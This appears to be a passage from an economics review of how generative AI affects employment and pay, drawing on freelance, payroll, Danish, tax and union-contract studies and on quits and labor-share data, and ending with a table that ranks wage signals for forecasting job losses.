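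Research on freelance platforms mostly documents a fall in the amount of work. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found large declines in job postings for writing, coding and image creation. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found that freelancers in exposed occupations lost both jobs and earnings. Other work reviewed in *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) found that demand fell by 20% to 50% for skills such as writing and translation, but held steady or grew for machine-learning programming and chatbot development.

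Earnings can fall because of fewer projects as well as lower rates. A fall in earnings points to cheaper or smaller projects only if it is proportionally larger than the fall in the number of projects.

The average price per project can also mislead. Suppose clients post 60 short blurbs at $50 and 40 long reports at $300, so the average project pays $150. AI then takes over 40 of the blurbs, and freelancers cut their prices by 10% on the rest of the work. The average project now pays $195, up 30%, although every rate has fallen and total earnings are down 22%.

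Stevens, who works at the expense-management company Ramp, instead studies the clients, using data on what several thousand US businesses paid to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, and to OpenAI and Anthropic, between 2021 and 2025. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%.

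To link the two, Stevens compares firms by how much they relied on marketplaces in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT. The most reliant firms cut the marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the least reliant, and raised the AI share by 0.8 points more. Stevens concludes that each dollar taken from freelancers went with only 3 cents of extra AI spending. (Dividing the two published changes gives about 5 cents.)

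The design probably overstates how much of this AI caused. Many firms use freelancers for one-off projects. A startup that hired a designer to build its website in the spring of 2022 counts as highly reliant, but it would have spent much less in 2025 with or without ChatGPT. The most reliant firms were also spending unusually large amounts on marketplaces in late 2021, so their spending was not steady beforehand. The AI figure also leaves out Google and Microsoft, and any staff a firm needed to put the tools to use.

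Spending on freelance work is its price multiplied by the amount bought, so a decline in spending alone cannot show whether rates or volume fell first. More than half of the firms that paid a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 paid nothing three years later, which points to volume, since lower rates alone would not reduce a firm's spending to zero. Because those firms had stopped buying, their accounts would not show any fall in the rates of the freelancers they used to hire.

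Testing whether freelance rates fell in the weeks before clients left would require monthly prices for a standard piece of work, such as a 500-word article or a one-page translation, along with the number of postings and the number of freelancers bidding on each.

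## Payroll and government records of AI-exposed workers

Employers have to calculate everyone's wages, so exact monthly records of employees' pay exist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payroll for US firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. The August 2026 version of their study follows the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month.

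### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, using the Eloundou ratings. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers the exposed occupations had in 2022, they had 89 in June 2026. They would have had 110 if they had kept pace with the other occupations, so the shortfall was 19%, up from 15% in July 2025.

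Older workers show no such gap. In the two most exposed fifths, employment among people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, total employment in the most exposed fifth still rose by 4%, compared with 6% across all occupations. The payroll records are therefore consistent with the findings of Apollo and of Azar and colleagues that exposed work has not shrunk much overall.

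Young workers became scarcer because firms hired fewer of them. Hiring and departures have both slowed since 2022 for every age group. The departure rate of young workers in highly exposed jobs fell at least as much as that of young workers in the least exposed jobs. A department with 100 workers aged 22 to 25, 30% of whom leave or turn 26 each year, needs 30 recruits a year to stay the same size. If it hires 25 a year instead, it will have 95 young workers after one year and 89 after three, without any layoffs.

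How people use AI also makes a difference. Anthropic's records separate conversations in which people hand a task over to Claude from those in which they work on it with the model. A one standard deviation increase in handing tasks over was associated with about 10% fewer young workers in an occupation, and the effect shrinks with age. Collaborative use was associated with no decline, and with about 2% more workers aged 41 to 49.

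### Base pay barely reacted

Average real base pay followed nearly the same path in more and less exposed occupations. The differences were also small when people who stayed with one employer and new hires were measured separately, which limits the effect of changes in the mix of workers.

Pay grew more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI among workers who stayed, including older workers. Starting pay had no visible connection with exposure for new hires aged 22 to 25, but it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older new hires.

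Brynjolfsson and colleagues chart these results without estimating the pay gaps, which they call small next to the 20-point gap in employment. A pay gap that is small by comparison can still matter. Their chart of stayers' pay runs from 2% below the November 2022 level to 4% above it, which is consistent with a loss of 2% or 3% in exposed jobs, about what the Apollo figures support.

They suggest two reasons why pay moved so little. One comes from Autor and Thompson's theory, in which automating simple tasks raises an occupation's pay and automating expert tasks lowers it. AI may be doing both, so that the effects cancel out. The other is wage stickiness.

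The study tests neither. If effects are canceling out, pay should be rising in some exposed occupations and falling in others, depending on which tasks AI takes over. The Dallas Fed's split by experience premium is a rough version of that check, and it found small effects in both directions. Wage stickiness would have to have held for three and a half years in which a simple freeze would have lowered real starting pay. For young recruits in exposed jobs, starting pay did not slip relative to other jobs. (This does not rule stickiness out, since Hazell and Taska found that advertised pay resists falling even after adjusting for inflation.)

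Base pay excludes bonuses, which could also have fallen substantially. If a financial analyst earns $100,000 in base pay and their employer cuts their bonus from $25,000 to $15,000, their total pay drops by 8%.

Base pay has therefore been a poor warning sign for the group that lost the most work. Young recruits' starting salaries did not change unusually after ChatGPT's release, even as hiring fell.

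### Other explanations for the missing jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Several other changes hit office work at about the same time, and the researchers test them by adding each one to a regression. This table gives the employment gap for 22-to-25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, in percentage points:

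| Adjusted for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 (not significant) |
| All three | −8.0 (not significant) | −5.1 (not significant) |

The reversal of the technology industry's hiring spree explains little of the estimate. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. These results also count against another possible explanation, a 2022 change in US tax law that stopped firms from immediately deducting software development costs.

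Accounting for interest rates makes little difference either, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. But the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work in 2022.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, make the strongest case that interest rates mattered. They used state unemployment insurance records to estimate the monthly probability that workers in each occupational group were claiming benefits. Workers in exposed occupations normally face a much lower risk than workers in occupations such as construction. The gap began to narrow in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and exposed workers' risk leveled off after the release. Once the researchers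 let the effect of interest rates vary with AI exposure, the release had no significant effect of its own.

That result and the payroll result can both be true because they concern different people. Unemployment claims come from workers who have lost a job, and new graduates often cannot claim. The payroll gap comes from young people whom firms never hired. The gap also kept widening after interest rates peaked and began to fall, which would not be expected if rates were the only cause.

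A further finding is harder to square with the payroll study. Frank and colleagues also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from the class of 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes had. That gap, too, opened before ChatGPT. On the other hand, after the release, graduates whose courses had covered more of the material that language models can handle found work faster, and earned more in their first job if it was in a highly exposed occupation. (The pay figures are Revelio's estimates, the same kind that Azar and colleagues use.)

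Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trend began earlier. In their data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022. The remaining 17 points took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level, where a correction after a boom should have stopped.

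Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job ads, find that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and the decline in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a decline linked to AI. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the difference in data.

Only the adjustment for education changes the result substantially, removing half of the gap or more. One interpretation is that pandemic schooling left graduates less prepared, and that the effect has been wrongly attributed to AI. Another is that AI especially replaces textbook knowledge, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data cannot fully separate the two, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. But exposed occupations with few graduates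 also lost young workers, which a decline in the quality of college education does not explain.

The 19% figure is probably too high for the country as a whole. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows a gap of 2 points between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. A recent change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference.

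### Danish workers who use chatbots

The US studies above infer AI's role from an occupation's exposure score. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) instead asked Danish workers whether they used AI and linked the answers to government records of monthly earnings and hours. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time on average, and the estimates ruled out any effect on their earnings larger than 1%, so any pay increase was at most a third the size of the time savings.

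*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the next version of the study, uses 25,000 responses from late 2024 and follows pay to December of that year. The margin is now 2%. Users earned 9% more than non-users where employers encouraged chatbots and 4% more where they did not, but these gaps predate ChatGPT and have not grown. The result is the same for daily users and for those who say they save over an hour a day. When asked directly, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

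Denmark has also seen fewer young people in several exposed occupations. Unlike the payroll researchers, Humlum and Vestergaard could check whether the employers that embraced AI were responsible. About 43% of workplaces encourage chatbot use. The share of early-career workers at these workplaces changed by no more than a third of a percentage point compared with other workplaces. Encouraging chatbot use can therefore explain at most 0.14 points of the overall decline of about 0.6 points, or less than a quarter.

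Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of workplaces is the best evidence against AI as the main cause, but it has two weaknesses. Around 41% of workers have used chatbots at work even where the employer does nothing to promote them, so the comparison workplaces also have workers who use AI. The comparison also treats a firm as a non-adopter if it stops hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would push their estimates toward zero.

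The pay comparison can also miss effects that AI users and non-users share. Suppose chatbots reduce demand for copywriters and every copywriter's pay falls by 5%, whether or not they use AI. The relative pay of users and non-users would not change, so the estimated effect would be zero. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem.

Humlum and Vestergaard reply that the 11 occupations have kept a steady share of about 20% of all Danish earnings and hours. A 5% fall in pay in these occupations would have reduced their share of earnings to about 19.2%, which would probably be noticeable, but a 2% fall would have reduced it only to 19.7%, which would be easy to miss.

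### Did Danish union contracts hold pay steady?

Makridis and Johnston object that collective agreements cover about 82% of Danish workers and only about 12% of Americans, so Danish pay is less free to respond. But the coverage figure makes Danish pay look more rigid than it is, because unions and employers have moved much of the bargaining to individual firms since the 1980s. Among covered workers in the 11 occupations, 59% have agreements that set no specific wage and leave it to the firm and its staff. Another 22% have agreements that set a minimum and leave the rest to the firm. Central agreements fix wages for the remaining 19%, including nearly all teachers.

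If contracts were holding pay steady, effects should be larger in occupations where workers bargain most freely. Software developers negotiate almost entirely at firm level, yet their estimated effect is as close to zero as the teachers'. Earnings changes also vary widely among similar Danish workers, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. Contracts alone therefore do not explain the near-zero result, although the estimates for single occupations are imprecise. Most of these workers negotiate pay once a year, so they had been through only about two rounds between ChatGPT's release and December 2024.

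In the Danish records, occupation change was the only outcome associated with chatbot use. Users were more likely to have changed occupation, often into IT support or office work, and the earnings of those who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers' earnings. Too few users changed occupation to raise the average, so a forecaster would see this shift in records of occupation changes long before it appeared in pay.

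### Exposed workers who gained

US tax records point to higher pay in exposed jobs, at least in the years just before chatbots spread. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026) linked a Census Bureau survey of firms about AI to W-2 forms, which report each employee's annual earnings. W-2 pay includes bonuses, so the study avoids the main weakness of the payroll data.

They took firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022 and estimated

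wage growth = worker's usual growth + firm's effect that year + β × (in an exposed occupation, after adoption) + error

As in Azar and colleagues' regression, the firm's effect means that β compares exposed workers with their own colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) scores occupations by how closely their tasks resemble the AI work that people describe on their resumes, and "exposed" here means the top tenth of occupations on that score. After adoption, exposed workers' pay grew 2% to 3% faster than their colleagues'. They were no more likely to lose their jobs, judging by sudden drops in earnings, and only slightly more likely to change employer.

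The average includes losses for exposed workers at firms that cut staff. Two years after adoption, these workers did worse by 5.7 to 7.3 log points, or roughly 6% to 7%. Pay and jobs fell at the same firms, but annual data cannot show which fell first.

These results provide little evidence about ChatGPT. The tax data end in 2023, and the survey counts any machine that can perceive, analyze and act as AI, so most adopters probably used older kinds of software. Chequer and colleagues are preparing an analysis of 2024 pay at firms that use chatbots.

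They also use the estimated wage gain to fit a model in which workers produce the data that firms need to automate their jobs. In the model, unemployment starts at 4.5% and rises to 6.3% in the long run if the skills AI can automate increase ninefold. It rises to 14.8% if AI also becomes a perfect substitute for the remaining skills. In that case, average wages end up 93% higher than at the start even though unemployment more than triples. The milder forecast depends on how well AI and workers complement each other, which the model bases on data from before chatbots were common.

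Two studies with broader data also find higher average pay. Makridis and Johnston compared industries within US states, using employer records that cover over 95% of employers. By 2024, one standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with 3.9% more employment and 4.8% more total wages, which implies about 0.9% higher pay per worker. Using a household survey, they found that wages began to rise in 2022, a year after output and employment did.

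However, they date the start of these gains to 2021 and credit early tools such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code. Frank and colleagues note that Copilot became publicly available only in June 2022 and cannot have changed much outside programming. The pandemic boom in office work more likely explains gains that began so early.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025, since updated with figures to mid-2026) compares occupations whose AI exposure rose by different amounts. After three years, average real hourly pay was about 2% higher in occupations where exposure rose more, with no significant change in employment. Dominski and Lee attribute the pay increase to a change in who held the jobs rather than to raises for individual workers, and describe the increase as the least robust of their main results.

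### Why the studies disagree about pay

| Study | Whose pay | Compared with | Data end | Pay in exposed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edlich and Slok | Everyone in the occupation | Other occupations | 2025 | 6.7% behind (2–3% is more plausible) |
| Azar and colleagues | New positions | Other occupations at the same office-based firm | June 2026 | 10.8% behind |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Stayers and new hires, base pay | Other occupations at ADP's clients | June 2026 | Stayers slightly behind, young recruits level |
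| Humlum and Vestergaard | Chatbot users | Non-users in the same occupation | December 2024 | Within 2% |
| Chequer and colleagues | Employees of firms that adopted AI | Colleagues | 2023 | Growing 2–3% faster |
| Dominski and Lee | Everyone in the occupation | Occupations with similar workforces | June 2026 | 2% ahead, because the workforce changed |

The studies agree more about jobs than their summaries suggest. Total employment in exposed occupations has held up reasonably well, while hiring has slowed. Azar and colleagues found that moves between employers dropped by more than a quarter, which implies the same slowdown. Their claim that jobs held steady does not hold for young office workers, whose numbers fell in both the payroll data and the Census survey.

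The Danish and tax-record results do not contradict the studies that find losses, because the Danish comparison cannot detect a pay cut that users and non-users share, and the tax records stop too early. The payroll study and the Apollo figures also both point to a small loss for people already in their jobs.

The real conflict is over starting pay. Azar and colleagues find that it has fallen far behind in exposed occupations, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of this among young recruits. Both studies cover the United States to June 2026 and use the Eloundou ratings. Both measure pay at the start of a job, so differences between new and existing staff cannot explain the disagreement.

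Payroll records, job advertisements and the official occupational averages all leave out most bonuses, so the choice between base pay and total pay also cannot explain why their results differ. If employers have been cutting bonuses in exposed jobs, workers have lost more than any of these studies report.

Revelio's wage modeling probably explains only a small part of the gap, since most of the loss also appears in the pay that employers advertise. But the advertised jobs have also changed. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analyzed 9.4 million US postings and found that employers have moved away from tasks that AI can do. About 52% of that shift since the third quarter of 2023 came from advertising different jobs and 39% from rewriting the tasks in similar ones. A lower advertised salary may therefore reflect a change in the job rather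 than lower pay for the same work.

The difference in comparison groups is the most promising explanation, as it was for the conflict with Indeed's data. Azar and colleagues compare an insurer's analysts with less exposed colleagues at the same insurer. The payroll study compares them with people in the least exposed occupations, mainly manual workers, cleaners and care workers, most of whom work for other employers. Analysts' pay could fall behind that of their colleagues and still keep up with that of workers in the least exposed occupations. The gap to explain may also be smaller than 10.8%, since the safer estimate for a job at a given rank is about 5%.

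Running Azar and colleagues' regression on ADP's records of new hires would resolve most of this conflict. ADP's data identify each worker's firm, occupation, start date and starting pay, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues have used a similar within-firm comparison for employment. The regression could start with all industries, then keep only the six office-based sectors, and then compare new hires only with others at the same firm. If the wage loss appears at one of these steps, the choice of industries or comparison group explains the conflict. If it never appears, the likely explanations are Revelio's modeled wages and the small share of advertisements that state pay. Adding bonuses would show whether base pay alone misses a loss.

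The three best datasets cannot show whether pay or hiring falls first, because none of them records both monthly pay and the month each firm began using AI. Firms are anonymous in the ADP data, so researchers cannot match them to surveys of AI use. The Danish survey had no question about when people started using chatbots, and the tax records give only annual pay.

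## Bargaining power: quits, union contracts and the labor share

If AI leads rival firms to stop hiring, workers lose their outside options before their pay suffers. Signs of bargaining power, such as how readily people quit, could then reveal the change earlier than wages do, and some are published monthly. But each also responds strongly to things other than AI.

### Quits

The quits rate is the share of employees who leave their jobs voluntarily in a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which collects data from employers. People usually quit when they have something better to go to, so a low rate suggests that good offers are scarce.

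The quits rate slipped to 2.1% in October 2026, according to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026). Employers hired at a rate of 3.4% and laid off only 1% of staff. Trading Economics' *US Job Quits at 2020-Lows* gives a lower quits rate of 1.8% for October 2025, and just under 3 million quits in February 2026, the fewest since August 2020. The number was back to 3.1 million by July, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026).

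*Rising Labor Market Anxiety and Declining Quits*, by Atlanta Fed economists Mohnen and Lee (2026), offers two explanations for the low quits rate. The first is weak demand for labor. Some firms are cutting their wage bills, some need fewer workers because of AI or expect to, and some are waiting for economic policy to settle, so workers have fewer openings to leave for. The second is that workers are afraid to move, because firms often lay off their newest recruits first and losing a job is worse when hardly anyone is hiring.

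When fear of AI keeps workers from quitting, it also reduces the number of openings. About half of US vacancies exist to replace someone who left. Suppose employers advertise 100 jobs, 50 of them to replace people who quit. If quits fall by 20%, employers advertise ten fewer jobs, even though none of them wants a smaller staff. Fear of AI could therefore slow hiring even where AI has replaced nobody.

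Tenure data also confirm that people are staying in their jobs longer. Median job tenure rose from 3.9 years in January 2024 to 4.1 in January 2026, the first increase since 2012 in a survey conducted every two years, according to EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026).

JOLTS breaks quits down by industry and workplace size but not by occupation, so it can't show directly whether workers exposed to AI are quitting less than others. The industry figures for October do not look like AI displacement. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both of which employ many exposed workers. Total openings rose by only 214,000, so openings in the rest of the economy fell on net. This is only one month of data, though, and openings may not lead to hires. The national hiring rate did not change.

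A forecaster can partly adjust for a general slowdown by checking how an industry's quit rate usually moves when the national rate falls. Suppose the quit rate in finance normally falls by 0.2 points when the national rate falls by 0.3. If the national rate falls by 0.3 again and the finance rate falls by 0.5, the extra 0.3 points need another explanation. AI is one candidate, but so are high interest rates and earlier overhiring. Comparing occupations within the same firm, as Azar and colleagues did for job-to-job moves, rules out more of these alternatives.

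### The pay gain from changing jobs

When employers compete for workers, people who change jobs usually get larger raises than people who stay. The Atlanta Fed's *Wage Growth Tracker* (2026) measures both. It matches people in a government household survey with their own answers a year earlier and reports the median change in hourly pay, before inflation. These are three-month averages:

| Month | Changed jobs | Stayed | Gap, in points |
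|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 4.5% | 3.7% | 0.8 |
| December 2025 | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.5 |
| January 2026 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 1.2 |
| July 2026 | 4.4% | 3.6% | 0.8 |
| August 2026 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |

The 2025 rows come from *3-Month Moving Average of Unweighted Median Hourly Wage Growth* (2026), a series in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database, as it stood in January 2026. The Atlanta Fed has made small changes to its method for 2023 to 2025, and its sample was 10% smaller than usual in late 2025, so the December dip may not mean much.

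The reward for moving was larger in August 2026 than a year earlier, but this may not mean that workers' outside options were holding up, because the people who move in a nervous market are not the same people who move in a confident one. Suppose five workers have offers that would raise their pay by 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. If all five accept, the median raise is 6%. If fear keeps those with offers below 5% from moving, the median raise among the three who move is 8%, even though the offers are the same. A large gap alongside a low quits rate may just mean that workers are accepting only the best offers.

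The tracker also defines job switchers broadly, as anyone whose industry or occupation differs from a year earlier or whose duties or employer changed in the past three months. An accountant who stays at the same firm but now spends the day checking an AI system's work could count as a switcher. Because the tracker needs both a current wage and one from a year earlier, it leaves out new graduates and people out of work, the groups that a hiring freeze hurts most.

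The tracker's published breakdowns include industry, age and education but not AI exposure. The household survey behind it records occupations, so researchers could add exposure scores. The same survey supplies a monthly series on moves between employers, measured as the number of movers in a month as a share of everyone employed the month before (Richmond Fed, 2024). In 2024, the Richmond Fed's economists linked a fall in switching to workers' fear of losing their jobs. Tracking both series by exposure would show whether exposed workers move less, gain less from moving, or both, though the sample for any single occupation would be small.

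### Fear of AI and measured losses

In August 2026, respondents to the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations put the chance that unemployment would be higher in a year at 44.4%, the highest since April 2020, but they expected to be fine themselves, according to Axios' *Perplexing labor market views* (2026).

Advisor Perspectives' *Americans Are Right to Be Worried About the Labor Market* (2026) reports that survey respondents in January still rated their chance of losing their job lower than before the pandemic. But they rated their chance of finding another job if they lost theirs lower than at any time in the survey's 12 years. The article describes these views as accurate for a market with few layoffs and little hiring.

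The perceived chance of finding another job matters most for pay because it directly affects a worker's outside option. The earlier bookkeeper's pay fell from $40 to $38 an hour when the outside option dropped from $30 to $26. If other firms pay $32 and being out of work is worth $12 in benefits, a bookkeeper who sees a 90% chance of finding another job has an outside option of 0.9 × 32 + 0.1 × 12 = $30. At a perceived chance of 70%, it is $26. The worker's belief affects pay even if it is wrong, so if headlines about AI convince bookkeepers that nobody will hire them, employers can pay less even if they haven't adopted AI.

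For most of the survey's history, people with lower incomes and less education were the most pessimistic about unemployment, and they were usually right. By June 2026, higher-income Americans were driving the increase in fear (Quartz, 2026). This change fits worry about AI unusually well, because well-paid office workers are the most exposed to AI. But they may equally be reacting to layoffs at technology firms or to news about AI that has not affected their own employer. The survey question is about unemployment and does not mention AI, so the answers do not show which reason applies.

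In surveys about AI, questions about what has already happened get less alarming answers than questions about the future. Most Claude users surveyed by Anthropic expected AI to be able to do more of their work within a year. But hardly any Danish chatbot users said AI had changed their earnings, and few service firms using AI reported layoffs in the New York Fed's business survey.

Forecasters would learn more by asking people the lowest pay they would accept for a new job, which economists call the reservation wage. The New York Fed asks this three times a year. If reservation wages fell among people in exposed occupations but not among others, employers could soon offer exposed workers less, whether or not the fear behind the fall was justified. Inflation, savings and unemployment benefits also affect the answers, so only the difference between the two groups would be evidence about AI.

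### Union contracts

Union contracts put a price on expectations about technology in a way that surveys don't, because each side has to give something up. Three recent US agreements covered AI or automation:

| Agreement | Pay | Limits on technology |
|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild of America and the Hollywood studios, 2023 | Most minimum rates up 5%, 4% and 3.5% over three years | AI output does not count as a writer's work. Studios cannot require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they hand over came from it |
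| The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the studios, 2023 | Most minimum rates up 7%, 4% and 3.5% | Studios need an actor's consent to create and use a digital replica and must pay for it. They must notify the union and bargain before using a fully synthetic performer in place of an actor |
| The International Longshoremen's Association and East and Gulf Coast port employers, 2024–2030 | Top basic hourly rate up from $39 to $63 | No fully automated terminals. Employers can bring in new technology only with protections for jobs |

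None of the three looks like the German bargains in which workers may have accepted lower pay for job security. The dockworkers' raise is about 8.3% a year for six years, roughly twice the growth in typical US pay. Just before the dockworkers' strike in October 2024, the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, said it had offered nearly 50% over the contract and would keep the existing wording on automation. After three days the employers agreed to about 62%, and in January 2025 the two sides settled automation terms that kept the limits.

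The ban on fully automated terminals also predates generative AI, since the 2018 contract had one. Dockworkers have fought over machinery since shipping containers replaced the loading of loose cargo in the 1960s. A forecaster can learn very little about AI from their contract, which mainly shows that cranes can replace dockworkers and that a union able to close every port from Maine to Texas can demand a great deal in return for allowing it.

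The writers' contract is more informative. When their strike began in May 2023, the studios had rejected the guild's proposals on AI and offered annual meetings about new technology instead. After 148 days, the studios accepted most of the limits, but not a ban on training AI with writers' scripts. The contract only reserves the guild's right to argue that such training is unlawful. On pay, the guild had asked for about 17% over three years, the studios had offered about 9%, and they settled on 13%. These figures show no sign that writers accepted smaller raises in exchange for the AI clauses. However, the strike was also about streaming payments and the number of writers on each show, and nobody knows what the raise would have been if AI had not been part of the negotiations.

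The writers probably expected AI to replace them, but the studios' agreement to limits on AI suggests that they expected it to save them less than a longer strike would have cost. Suppose a studio expects AI to save it $50 million over the life of the contract, and another month of strike would cost it $100 million. It will accept the limits to end the strike a month sooner. If it expected to save $500 million, it would hold out for longer. Strikes by stronger unions cost employers more, so limits won by those unions are weaker evidence about the technology.

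Only some of the clauses protect jobs. Under the actors' contract, a studio that uses a replica of an actor it has hired, instead of calling the actor back to the set, owes pay for the days the work would have taken, so it saves on production but not on that actor's wages. The writers' AI clauses protect credit and fees but do not stop a studio from ordering fewer scripts. Separate rules in the writers' contract set, for most series, a minimum number of writers that rises with the number of episodes.

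Renewals should reveal more than first contracts because both sides have learned what the technology can do. Both Hollywood contracts ran until the middle of 2026. If studios offer large raises to loosen a limit that cost them little in 2023, their estimate of what AI could save them has gone up, and a forecaster can roughly estimate the increase from the size of the offer. But a union's strength and the industry's health also change between rounds. Hollywood made fewer shows after 2022 for reasons that had little to do with AI.

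Few other contracts could provide this signal, because programmers, analysts and other exposed office workers in the United States seldom have a collective agreement.

### The labor share

The labor share is the most quoted of these measures and the least suited to detecting AI labor substitution. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports the lowest share for nonfarm businesses since the series began in 1947. The share fell to 52.7% the next quarter, according to the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the revised release dated December 8.

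The bureau revises these figures as better data arrive:

| Quarter of 2026 | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| Second | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Third | | 52.7% |

The first-quarter estimates come from Indeed Hiring Lab and *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), and the first estimate for the second quarter comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). The revision to the first quarter was four times the size of the drop between the second and third estimates, so a drop of 0.1 points is too small to read much into.

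A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income (the total income earned in the economy), also fell to a low in the third quarter of 2026, at 49.6%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Corporate profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The two measures differ in level partly because the business figure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn for their labor.

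Because pay is the labor share times output per worker, the share falls whenever real pay grows more slowly than productivity. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.4% and real hourly compensation rose 0.7%. If consumer prices and business prices rose at the same rate, that gap would have lowered the labor share from about 53.6% to 52.7%.

The labor share also cannot show whether pay or jobs are cut first. A firm with $1 million in output and ten workers earning $60,000 each has a labor share of 60%. That share falls to 57% whether the firm cuts everyone's pay by 5% or cuts staff hours by 5% while keeping output the same.

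Whether real pay is rising depends on the measure. Real hourly compensation rose, but real average hourly earnings fell 0.7% in the year to September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent*. Compensation includes benefits and bonuses, which the earnings figure mostly omits, so total pay can grow while the typical paycheck loses purchasing power.

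Most of the long decline in the labor share happened before ChatGPT. Phillips's chart peaks at 66.2% in late 1960 and stays mostly between 54% and 57% after 2010. Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the fall from 2001, after decades between 60% and 65%, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Older kinds of automation are one cause. Leduc and Liu attribute about half of the drop between 2000 and 2018 to automation and the threat of it. Economists have also blamed imports that replaced labor-intensive production, weaker unions, and the difficulty of deciding how much of a self-employed person's income counts as pay.

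The labor share can also fall when sales move toward firms that need few workers. Suppose two firms each have half of a market, one paying out 70% of its revenue to workers and the other 40%. The average is 55%. If the second firm's share of the market grows to 60%, the average falls to 52%, although neither firm has changed its pay or automated anything. The AI boom could lower the labor share in the same way, by raising the profits of firms that sell chips and computing power, even if AI replaced no office workers.

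Productivity growth can push the labor share down for a few quarters because pay takes time to catch up. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, while hours worked did not change. But productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, close to its average of 2.2% since 1947, so the third-quarter jump may not reflect AI. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains so far predate AI.

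The pay losses that researchers have linked to AI are also too small to stand out in the labor share. Apollo estimates them at $28 billion a year, which is probably too high. Even a loss of that size would lower the labor share of a $30 trillion economy by only about 0.1 percentage points, less than the revision to a single quarter's figure.

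## Using wage signals to forecast job losses and set policy

Forecasters can choose among several pay signals, but none has a track record for AI. The table ranks them by how much they would probably help predict job losses in a single exposed occupation. The order is a judgment based on the theory and data for each signal, since nobody has measured how far ahead of employment any of them moves. Entry-level hiring is the main rival signal, though it is not a measure of pay.

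| Rank | Signal | Expected lead | Delay in publication | Noise | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry-level hiring | Perhaps years ahead of total employment | One to two months | Moderate | Interest rates, remote work, the end of the pandemic hiring boom |
| 2 | Job-to-job moves | Months, probably ahead of pay | About a month nationally, with no official series by AI exposure | High for one occupation | Fear of moving, a general hiring slowdown |
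| 3 | Starting wages | Months, if employers can lower their offers | Weeks in private payroll data | High | Seniority of new hires, minimum wages |
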